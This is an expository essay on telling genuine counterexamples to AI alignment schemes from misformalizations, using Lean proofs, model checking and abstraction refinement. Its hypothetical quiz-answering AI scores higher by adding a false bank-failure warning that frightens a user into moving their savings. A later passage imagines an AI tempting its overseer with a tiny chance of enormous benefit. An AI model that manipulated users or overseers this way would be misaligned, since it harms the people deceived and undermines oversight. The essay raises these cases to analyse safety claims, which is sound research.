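# When a counterexample refutes an alignment scheme and when it refutes only the formalization

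## Schemes, formal statements and counterexamples

An alignment scheme is a proposal for building, training or using an AI system so that it does what its designers want. Most schemes come with a safety claim, such as that the system will not deceive its users or will let its operators switch it off. Researchers can test such a claim roughly as mathematicians test a conjecture. They write it as a formal statement with explicit definitions and assumptions, and then people or AI systems search for a counterexample, a case that meets every assumption but violates the conclusion. A counterexample proves the formal statement false, but it doesn't necessarily refute the scheme, because the statement may be a poor rendering of the intended claim. People who agree on the mathematics can therefore still disagree about what it refutes.

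### Four layers

"The scheme" can mean any of four things. The *intended scheme* is the proposal as its authors meant it, including their unstated assumptions. The *written description* is the paper or blog post that explains it. The *formalization* is a mathematical statement meant to capture the scheme and its safety claim, and someone other than the authors may have written it. The *built system* is the program that engineers train and run, which may differ from the other three.

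A formalization is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the informal claim, and a *misstatement* (many papers write "misformalization") if it does not. A counterexample is *formally valid* if it satisfies the formal assumptions and violates the conclusion, which is a mathematical question. A formally valid counterexample is *genuine* if it also corresponds to a failure of the intended scheme, and *spurious* if it does not.

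Pure mathematics has the same layers. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It distinguishes the proposition encoded for the computer, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that the publicity attributes to it. In one case, an early audit reported an apparent error in a lemma about the probability of failure, which the manuscript wrote as a W with a bar over it. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, changing failure to success. The objection was plausible against the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample, but the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page, because the manuscript did not contain that formula.

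### Why one case is enough

Safety claims are usually universal. "Every system trained this way is safe" has the form "for every x, if x meets assumptions A, then x has property C". A single x that meets A but lacks C refutes the claim, no matter how many well-behaved systems people have seen. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets out this logic for computer programs. In that paper, the safety of a program P is a statement about all numbers of a certain kind, so if the statement is false, P commits a violation at some particular numbers x₀ and s₀.

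This is why counterexamples are attractive as a test. They can be short, and a sceptic can check one without following the long search that produced it. But because a universal statement covers every case its wording admits, a search program may return a degenerate case that the authors never thought to exclude, rather than an interesting one.

Computer scientists who work on consensus protocols, the rules by which a group of machines agree on one order of events, have had to plan for this. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes AI-GREEMENT, an AI system that looks for flaws in such protocols. When an attempted proof of safety turns up a counterexample, the AI agent is supposed to check whether the fault lies in an inaccurate encoding or in the protocol its designers intended, with humans reviewing the answer where necessary. The system has also found real faults, including one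 in a published protocol whose rules allowed two machines to carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders.

### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof of a formal statement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, and its kernel does the checking. To refute a universal statement in Lean, one proves its negation, usually by giving a counterexample and proving that it is one. A disproof is therefore a proof, with the same guarantee and limits as any other.

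According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the kernel certifies only that a given proof establishes a formal statement. It does not certify that the statement matches the intended problem, or that the problem made sense.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean using Lean's natural numbers, and the code would compile. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample to the Lean statement. A Lean disproof of that statement would be correct, but Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true.

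Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this one, but others are harder to spot when a statement depends on more definitions. Buzzard mentions a Lean formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library, Mathlib, just to state the conjecture.

A sound certificate can also cover less than its readers suppose. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was the claim that every space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure, the extra structure needed to do calculus on it. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers refuting the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers assert that infinitely many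 exist. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, so the Lean proof shows that the conjecture is false, but the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples rests on the papers.

The written argument may not match the formal one either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language. They point out that an AI whose only target is code that Lean accepts can change the meaning of an argument. Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where they argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. Such a mismatch does not invalidate the Lean theorem, but it means that the theorem does not support the prose proof.

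The proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The proof, which its publisher had produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in the kernel, and an out-of-date version of an independent checker accepted it because of a separate bug (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, and de Moura (2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*) reports that one of them has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, assuming set theory is consistent. These changes reduce the risk of accepting an invalid proof, and users can reduce it further by rerunning a proof through several kernels. Extra kernels don't catch a misstatement, though, because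 they all check the same file.

In *Palomar*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) separates three checks on a Lean result: that the proof passes, that it contains no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statement matches the informal description. Palomar, a public registry of Lean results that Tao helps to run, does the first two mechanically and uses a large language model for the third. Tao stresses that this procedure falls well short of human peer review.

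### Why the question presses now

AI systems now produce machine-checked refutations faster than people can judge what they refute. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models had spent about three hours on each result, according to Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman objects that the problems counted as solved before any mathematician had had time to look. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the whole enterprise, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complain that mathematicians must spend days examining the definitions before they can start on the proofs.

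That is too pessimistic as a general rule. In July 2026 Buzzard received an AI-generated counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry, and asked for it in Lean. The file was 1,076 lines long, but he writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he needed less than five minutes to satisfy himself that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. The check was quick because other people had already done the slow work of agreeing on the definitions and putting them in a library.

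*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, reports that a formal proof confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The proof was checked against a statement that contributors had written and vetted beforehand. But when the project's maintainers inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find across the collection, they mostly discover errors in the formal statements.

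Alignment research has no comparable library of agreed definitions for "deceive", "manipulate" or "affect the world", so its refutations are likely to look more like the second kind of case, at least for a while. In his writing on handing alignment research over to AI systems, Joe Carlsmith is hopeful about work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, but much less so about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Assessing a counterexample to an alignment scheme takes both formal work, to check it against the formal statement, and conceptual work, to decide whether that statement captured the scheme.

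### Policies, rewards and a running example

Many formalizations of alignment schemes use a *Markov decision process*, a model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the current state of the world and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected reward. For example, a robot might move between two rooms, left and right. At each step it can stay or cross, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it ends the step in the right-hand room. The optimal policy is to cross from the left and stay on the right. If both rooms gave a reward of 1, all four possible policies would be optimal, including the one that crosses at every step.

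In a hypothetical scheme, designers are building a system that answers quiz questions. They worry that a capable system might pursue its own projects in the wider world, so they reward it only for its present answer. They reason that because later events earn it no reward, it has no motive to influence them. Their safety claim is that no optimal policy affects the world after the episode ends, where an episode is one run from the question to the last score.

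A colleague formalizes this as a Markov decision process in which the agent decides only once. A question comes up, the policy π gives an answer, and the answer stays on the questioner's screen for T steps. At each step t the questioner gives it a score, r(t), which may depend on the question and the answer. The policy's reward is the average score:

J(π) = ( r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ) / T

Any answer leaves some trace, if only in the questioner's memory. The colleague therefore draws up a list of things that the system ought to leave alone, such as the questioner's savings and other people's computers. W(π) stands for the condition of those things after the episode, and W(∅) for the condition they would have been in had the system stayed silent. The designers take for granted that a true answer to a quiz question disturbs none of them. The formal claim is then:

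For every environment, question, reward function r, length T and policy π: if J(π) ≥ J(π′) for every policy π′, then W(π) = W(∅).

An AI system goes looking for counterexamples and returns with three.

(a) Suppose the episode has length zero (T = 0), so it ends before anyone has scored the answer. The average is then 0/0, which is undefined on paper but equals zero in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this convention among the hazards of writing statements in Lean. It gives every policy J(π) = 0, so every policy is optimal, including one whose answer persuades the questioner to wire their savings to a stranger.

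(b) The reward is constant. The questioner gives every answer 5 out of 10, so every policy averages 5, and the answer that empties the savings account and the correct answer are both optimal.

(c) The answer is manipulative. The questioner rates a correct answer 9. If the answer also warns that their bank is about to fail and they must move their money tomorrow, the questioner is frightened and grateful and rates it 10. The optimal policy therefore gives the warning, and the questioner moves the money the next day.

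All three counterexamples are formally valid, but the zero-length episode looks spurious. Nobody trains a system on episodes that contain no scores. The case, which someone working on paper would never have come across, depends on a convention about division that has nothing to do with question-answering.

The manipulative answer looks like a genuine counterexample to the scheme. It doesn't depend on an odd convention or missing data, only on a questioner who can be persuaded. It also exposes the weak point in the designers' argument that a system with no stake in the future would not interfere with it. Such a system can still change the future, because the answer that scores best now may have consequences.

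The constant reward is harder to classify. A designer could fairly object that it teaches a system nothing, that nobody would choose it, and that it gives harmful answers no advantage. A critic could reply that the claim covered every optimal policy, including ties, and that a bored questioner might plausibly give every answer the same mark. The tie counts against the designers if they meant that the reward would hold the system back from the outside world, but not if they meant only that the reward would never push the system towards it.

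## When a refutation carries over from a model to the real system

Engineers who verify computer chips also have to tell genuine counterexamples from spurious ones, and they have an exact account of the difference from *model checking*. In model checking, a program explores the states a design can reach and looks for a violation of its specification. A chip often has too many states to explore them all, so engineers check a simplified model and then need to know which results also hold for the chip.

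### Systems and models as sets of behaviours

A *behaviour* is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. Let S be the set of behaviours the real system can produce, M the set the model can produce, and B the set of harmful behaviours. The system is safe if S and B share no members.

A model is an *over-approximation* if S ⊆ M, which means that it can do everything the system can do and perhaps more. It is an *under-approximation* if M ⊆ S, which means that it can do only things the system can do. Each relation supports one inference, and each proof takes a line:

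- If S ⊆ M and M contains no harmful behaviour, then S contains none, because a harmful member of S would also be a member of M.
- If M ⊆ S and M contains a harmful behaviour, then S contains it too, because every member of M is a member of S.

Swapping the relations breaks both arguments. An over-approximation may contain a harmful behaviour outside S, which is a spurious counterexample. An under-approximation may omit a harmful behaviour of the system, so a proof that the model is safe covers only part of the system.

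| Relation of model to system | Does a proof of safety carry over? | Does a counterexample carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation (S ⊆ M) | Yes | Only if the system can reproduce it |
| Under-approximation (M ⊆ S) | Not automatically | Yes |
| Neither | Not automatically | Only if the system can reproduce it |

Ordinary testing is the most familiar under-approximation. Every recorded run is something the system can do, so a failure in one is a real failure, but a clean record proves little about untried runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

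Both inferences concern claims that something never happens. For claims that something *can* happen, the safe direction is reversed. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) describes a planner for robot arms that must avoid some regions and reach others. The planner divides the space of possibilities into cells. It labels a cell unsafe if any part of it touches an unsafe region, but labels it a goal only if the whole cell lies inside the target. Some alignment claims also need care in both directions. "The operators can always switch the system off" means that in every situation some action of theirs will work. A proof of this doesn't carry over if the model gives the operators a button they won't have in the real system.

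Engineers can construct a model of a chip design so that S ⊆ M is certain, but for a physical machine the inclusion is an empirical hypothesis. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start from an ordinary model, which may predict a machine's motion well on average, and add just enough uncertainty for it to cover every measured run. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that researchers can check the inclusion on their samples but can't prove it in general. Lützow and her co-authors therefore derive bounds on the probability that the model also covers unseen runs.

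They also give an example of a model that admits too much. A pendulum hangs at rest until a random nudge moves it a distance a to one side or the other. The next two readings of its position are the same, so they are either (a, a) or (−a, −a). A model that records only which readings are possible at each moment is right about each reading separately, but it omits the connection between them, so it also admits (a, −a), which the pendulum can't produce.

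### Replaying a counterexample

Merging states, a standard way to simplify a finite system, loses connections in the same way. An engineer groups the states into clusters and lets the model move from cluster X to cluster Y whenever some state in X leads to some state in Y. A cluster counts as a starting point if it contains a starting state. Every run of the system then traces a path through the clusters, so the model is an over-approximation. But a path through the model can enter a cluster at one state and leave it from another, which no real run can do.

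*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light. The real light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose the model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" leads to itself, and the model contains a run in which the light never turns red again.

Their procedure finds such runs and removes them:

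1. Build a coarse model by merging states, and check it. If the model is safe, so is the system, and the procedure stops.
2. If the check returns a counterexample, replay it in the real system. Begin with the starting states in the path's first cluster, find every state they lead to in the next cluster, then every state those lead to in the one after, and so on. If any states are left at the end of the path, the counterexample is real, and the procedure reports it and stops.
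3. If the replay runs out of states before the end, the counterexample is spurious. Take the last cluster that the replay reached and split it, separating the states that the replay reached from the states that lead onwards. Then check the new model.

A workshop saw with four states is enough to show how this works:

- State 1: the saw is off.
- State 2: the saw is running with its guard closed.
- State 3: the saw is running with its guard open.
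- State 4: the saw has injured its operator.

The saw can move between states 1 and 2. It could also go from 3 to 4, but a lock holds the guard shut while the saw is running, so no transition leads into 3. Starting from state 1, the saw never injures anyone.

Suppose an engineer regards the guard as a detail and merges states 2 and 3 into "running". The model now has a transition from 1 to {2, 3}, because 1 leads to 2, and a transition from {2, 3} to 4, because 3 leads to 4. The checker returns a path to harm:

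1 → {2, 3} → 4

In the replay, the real saw goes from state 1 to state 2 and then gets stuck, because 2 does not lead to 4. The counterexample is therefore spurious. The step to 4 starts from state 3, so the procedure splits 2 from 3. The new model has no path from 1 to 4, which proves that the saw is safe.

Now suppose the lock is worn and the guard can spring open while the saw is running, so that 2 leads to 3. A checker that looks for the shortest path will return the same counterexample as before, and the replay will fail at the same point, because the saw still can't go straight from 2 to 4. After the split, the checker finds 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, and this path is real. A failed replay rules out one path but doesn't show that the system is safe. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) likewise cautions that paths of other lengths to an error may remain after a refinement.

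The longer journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003), calls a state like 2 a dead end and a state like 3 a bad state. A larger cluster may also contain irrelevant states, which the replay does not reach and which do not lead onwards, so they can go on either side of the split. Finding the split that keeps the model as small as possible is computationally intractable in general, so the paper uses a quick method that finds a good enough split.

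The procedure always ends because every split adds a cluster and the system has finitely many states. In the worst case, it continues until each cluster contains a single state and the model is identical to the system, but it can stop much sooner. On a Fujitsu design for a multimedia chip, which was too large for two existing model checkers, the procedure needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

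### Models that carry both approximations

A *modal transition system* combines an over-approximation and an under-approximation in one model. Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* explains how to build one by merging states into clusters. Cluster X has a *may* transition to cluster Y if some state in X leads to Y, and a *must* transition if every state in X does. The system is safe if no path of may transitions reaches harm, and unsafe if a path of must transitions reaches harm from a starting state. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", and the engineer has to refine the model.

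In the merged model of the saw, the transition from 1 to {2, 3} is a must transition, but the one from {2, 3} to 4 is only a may transition because state 2 does not lead to 4. The check therefore returns "unknown", whereas checking the ordinary model produced a false alarm. According to Godefroid, such a model takes no more work to build than an over-approximation alone, and both its proofs and its counterexamples hold for the system.

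### Idealized agents are often neither

Alignment theorists often study idealized agents, which have unlimited computing power or always choose the optimal policy. Such a model isn't necessarily an over-approximation of the real system. An agent with unlimited computing power could carry out any plan that a weaker agent could find, but it picks the best plan available to it, which the weaker agent may be unable to find.

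In the quiz-answering example, suppose that a limited system can find only the correct answer, which scores 9, while an unlimited system also finds the option of adding the false warning about the bank, which scores 10. The limited system gives the correct answer and the unlimited one adds the warning, so they behave differently even though their options overlap. Neither a proof that one of them is safe nor a counterexample would carry over to the other.

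Assuming exact optimality also leaves out mistakes. A perfect chess player never throws away a won game and finds wins that no human would see. So a theorem about perfect players doesn't rule out a human blunder, and a counterexample that depends on perfect play may be beyond any human. Trained policies may likewise make mistakes that an optimal policy wouldn't, and may fail to find the strategy a counterexample depends on.

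Some models also assume a perfectly rational overseer. Real overseers get tired and frightened, so a proof that relies on this assumption can miss real failures. But a counterexample may rely on it too. For example, an AI might offer its overseer a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous benefit. An overseer who strictly maximized expected value would accept, while most people would ignore the offer.

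Even a small idealization can break both inclusions. Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results, and the outcome of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an input may be safe for the exact network but unsafe for the deployed one, or vice versa. Every verification program they tested missed bad behaviour in some of the networks they had altered to exploit rounding. This refutes the assumption that a proof about the exact network covers the deployed one, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary network would go wrong.

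A refutation in an idealized model can carry over to the real system when the idealization gives the designers extra power. *unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, argues that a problem nobody can solve with infinite computing power is certainly unsolvable with a real computer. This is correct, because any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an infinite one, so a proof that no program works on the infinite computer covers all the real programs.

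The success of an idealized design doesn't carry over in this way. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching every legal line of play, which no real computer could do, and the computer Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. The article also warns that nobody can run code written for an unlimited computer, so some errors are more likely to go unnoticed, and that an idealization can remove the difficulty being studied. For example, a theorist studying how an AI could safely build its own successor might assume that the AI can simulate the successor exactly. The AI must then be larger than its successor, so the model leaves out successors that are at least as capable as the AI.

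Researchers can try to recover an over-approximation by widening the model, for example by replacing "optimal policy" with "any policy that scores within 5% of the optimum", or "rational overseer" with "any overseer whose scores are wrong by at most two points". Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee relative to a mathematical model of the world, and ask that this model conservatively over-approximate all relevant effects "if feasible". That condition matters because a wider model also admits more spurious counterexamples. If the model allows a questioner to do anything after reading an answer, then every answer is dangerous in the model, even that the capital of France is Paris.

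### Replays outside the model

If the real system exists, researchers can test a counterexample on it. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They counted a test as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of 1,294 simulations. They then repeated two of the unsafe cases and five of the safe ones on a test track, with a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

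The unsafe cases produced unsafe behaviour in five of eight runs, and in one of those runs the car hit the dummy. The safe cases stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs. In the exception, the simulated car had kept 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. The numbers are small, but the simulator's counterexamples were clearly good leads, even though neither a safe nor an unsafe result in simulation guaranteed the same result in the real car. One of the unsafe cases went wrong in two runs and passed in two others, so a tester who had tried it only once might have dismissed it as spurious.

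An alignment scheme that exists only as a proposal can't be run on a test track and has no list of states and transitions to check, so someone has to describe the replay in words. For each step of the formal counterexample, they explain who would be acting in practice, what that actor would know, and why the next step would follow. The counterexample is probably genuine if every step has a plausible counterpart in practice. A step without one points to something the formalization left out, as the saw's merged model left out the position of the guard.

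This test is much weaker than the one Clarke and his co-authors devised. The list of transitions shows whether state 2 leads to state 4, but two sensible people may disagree about whether a nervous questioner would really move their savings, and a vivid story may sway them more than it should. An informal scheme also has no fixed set of states, so the rounds of counterexample and refinement may never end. And the original procedure only separates states that are already distinct in the real system, whereas someone revising a formalization can add any assumption, including one that hides a real danger.

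### The three counterexamples replayed

The formal claim about the quiz system is broader than the scheme in one way and narrower in another, so it is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of it. It covers every reward function and episode length, including some that nobody would use. But it covers only policies with the highest possible score, which a trained system may not reach, so even a proof of the claim would not have shown that a trained system was safe. The counterexamples all need a replay.

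The zero-length episode fails at the first step, because the scheme has no training session without scores. The formalization treated episodes with and without scores as one case, and separating them removes the counterexample. As with the worn lock, this doesn't make the claim true, since the manipulative answer is still available.

The replay of the constant reward gets further, because a questioner could well give every answer the same mark. In the next step, the system chooses the harmful answer from those that tie. In Godefroid's terms, this is a may transition but not a must transition. Which tied answer a real system would give depends on how it behaved before training and on how the training method treats ties, and the formalization includes neither. The replay therefore ends in "unknown" until somebody supplies those details.

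It's easy to believe that a frightened questioner would reward the warning in the manipulative answer and later move the money. The weakest step is finding the warning, which a trained system might never do. But a system doesn't have to be optimal, or even plan, to find it. If it tries many answers during training and a few contain warnings, their higher scores will tend to make warnings more common.

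To test the story, the designers could ask volunteers to score answers with and without an alarming remark, then train a small system on those scores and count how often it raises an alarm.

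## How formal statements come to say something else

In January 2026, a project on the prime number theorem needed an inequality in Lean. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, translated it from the written version, and Google DeepMind's automated prover AlphaProof proved the translation very quickly, but the translation stated the wrong inequality. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, traces the mistake to division. Lean treated the 3 and the 2 in n^(3/2) as natural numbers and rounded their quotient down, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. The code compiled and looked right, and Tao admits he did not review it carefully enough.

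Tao calls this a minor speed bump. A human formalizer might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove, and anyone who tried to use it later in the project would have found the mistake anyway. Refutations of alignment schemes usually lack that second safeguard, because nobody has to build another proof on them.

### Six types of misstatement

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misstatements into three levels, according to where the fault lies. At the translation level, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, and whoever formalized it made a mistake. An underspecified statement is accurate but omits details that expert readers would fill in. At the source level, the informal text itself differs from what its author intended. The paper divides these levels into six types and counts the 291 misstatements that contributors to the collection have fixed:

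| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols in an unexpected way, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooks how Lean handles a type of number or an operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer changes the content, for example by omitting a stated assumption | 140 (48%) |
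| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relies on something that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as authors repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error or is clearly not as intended | 1 (0.3%) |

The error with Tao's inequality was semantic. Another semantic error was in the definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The first version required every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

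One formalization misrepresented a question about whether graphs with certain properties exist, because it fixed the set of vertices in advance and covered only graphs on that set. Another missed an implicit convention in a problem about sets of whole numbers up to N. The problem's author, the mathematician Ben Green, meant it for large N, but the formalization covered every N from 1 upwards.

One reporting error is in a problem that Paul Erdős and András Hajnal published in 1968, which asked for a certain quantity to be at most a given value. Erdős's 1969 restatement omitted "at most", and that version has a trivial solution. The only mathematical error is in Erdős Problem 728, where the source omitted an upper bound, making the literal question trivial.

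These percentages describe the errors that people and provers happened to find in one collection. A Lean expert can fix most translation errors without knowing the field, but source errors tend to need a specialist. The table may therefore understate source errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) lists 18 statements in its own benchmark that are false as written, lack context or use an undefined term. Some of the false ones were already false in the source, including a claim about products of spaces that fails when one factor is empty and the other isn't compact.

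The mix would probably be different in alignment. Even a loosely worded Erdős problem is more precise than a blog post about keeping an AI system honest, so someone formalizing the post has to supply many more of the conventions.

### How often it happens

The maintainers of the collection also audited a random sample of 100 statements and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven had minor shifts in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were unprovable as stated. The remaining three were weaker than the intended claims, so a prover could succeed without establishing those claims. The sample contained no open conjectures, and 34 statements were simple tests of definitions, so the error rate for research problems could well differ.

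In an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five Lean benchmarks, which are sets of problems for comparing provers, and obtained 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings. The largest group is 1,518 divisions where the checker couldn't establish that the divisor was nonzero, and many of those may be harmless.

Only 398 findings come with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault. Half of these, 199, are in a single benchmark whose files state facts as axioms instead of as theorems to prove, and 79 are counterexamples to the formal statements. The counts also cover 13 versions of the five benchmarks without adjusting for overlap. Two versions contain the same formalizations, divided differently into files, so the same 74 findings are counted twice. Dividing 4,833 by the roughly 10,000 problems would therefore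 not give an error rate.

The audit shows that misstatements can make provers' success rates too low or too high. The researchers took 20 statements with certified faults, corrected them by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the faulty statements, but one solved three of the corrected ones and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, however, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' success rates.

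### Dropped assumptions

For judging a refutation, the effect of a misstatement matters more than its cause. If the formalization drops an assumption, the formal claim covers more cases than the informal one, and a single counterexample among the extra cases is enough to refute it. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) drop assumptions on purpose to create unfaithful versions of a statement, which help them devise tests for faithfulness.

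The extreme value theorem in calculus says that a continuous function on a non-empty, closed and bounded set of real numbers reaches a largest value somewhere on the set. If a formalization leaves out "non-empty", the formal statement is false even though the theorem is true. The empty set is closed and bounded, and any function on it counts as continuous, but it contains no point where the function could reach a largest value.

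Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a similar slip in an olympiad problem about 997 points in a plane. The task is to show that pairs of these points have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, they have only one midpoint.

Arithmetic can add stray cases too. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. One of the audited problems concerns two sets of numbers, where a and b are positive whole numbers:

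- M contains every number of the form a² + 1, so M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …}.
- N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, so N = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}.

The claim that M is a proper subset of N is true. But in Lean, b² − 4b evaluates to 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the formula gives 5 each time. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, without 1 and 2. Since 2 is still in M, the formal claim is false, and N is instead a subset of M.

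Counterexamples like these are easy to find, because a search program can try empty sets and small numbers first. The zero-length episode in the quiz example is one of them, because the colleague who formalized the scheme forgot to require at least one score.

Suppose the designers of an AI system claim that in every situation some operator can switch it off. If the formalization allows the set of operators to be empty, the claim fails. This counterexample is genuine if the system keeps running at night when the office is empty, even though it may look like a technicality to designers who assumed there would always be operators.

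### Added and contradictory assumptions

Adding an assumption makes the formal claim cover fewer cases. If the assumption excludes the real counterexamples, the formal claim becomes provable even though the intended claim is false.

Some added assumptions are mild. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a competition problem whose Lean version included three extra assumptions, each stating that some expression was not zero. The theorem is true without them, and a prover can derive them, but including them left the prover with less to prove.

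Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. One problem in the ICML audit concerned an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with smallest period N. To express "smallest", the formalization required that no number below N be a period. But zero is below N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean zero counts as a period of every word. The formal statement was therefore *vacuously* true, because no word could satisfy its assumptions. A model derived the contradiction in a few lines and proved the statement without doing any of the intended mathematics, and Lean correctly accepted the proof.

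People make this kind of mistake on paper too. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) discusses a well-known convergence theorem for inverse problems, which involve reconstructing causes from measurements. The theorem assumes that a single rule for choosing a parameter works for every value of a certain constant, but some standard rules are tuned to one value. The theorem is true, but its assumption can hold only in degenerate cases. A set of lecture notes had used the theorem to prove that several methods converge. Those proofs fail, although the methods do converge.

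Swapping the order of quantifiers can also empty a claim of its content. The extreme value theorem says that there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Swapping the quantifiers gives the statement that for every y there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. An alignment claim could go wrong in the same way. "There is an overseer who would catch any lie" is a stronger claim than "for any lie there is an overseer who would catch it", which could hold even if each overseer caught only one lie and nobody knew which overseer to ask.

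A safety claim can rest on requirements that contradict each other. For example, designers might propose that a system is safe if every action it takes, including waiting, has prior approval from its overseer. The overseer can approve an action only in reply to a request, and sending a request is itself an action. The first request would therefore need an approval that nobody could have given, so no system can follow the rule. Any claim about all systems that follow the rule is then provable because there are none, including the claim that they are all safe and the claim that they are all unsafe.

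This failure is easy to miss during a search for counterexamples because the search finds none, which is also the result the designers would hope for if the scheme were sound.

### Silent correction

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls it *silent correction* when a false informal claim is translated into a true formal statement. The reverse is *error induction*, in which a correct claim becomes a false formal statement, as happened to the 997 points. The paper uses *semantic drift* for cases where the translation changes the meaning but its truth or falsity doesn't reveal the change.

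The experiment started with 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning from solutions that human experts had judged error-free. A language model altered each step slightly to make it wrong, and a panel of three language models judged that this had worked in about 98% of cases. Eight AI systems then translated both the original and the altered steps into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of an altered step, the translator had almost certainly repaired the error. The method undercounts these repairs because the prover sometimes can't settle a statement.

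Four of the systems were models trained specifically to write Lean, and all four often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also had the highest rate of silent correction. Four general-purpose models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this considerably less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since a model trained on provable statements may learn to produce them whatever the input.

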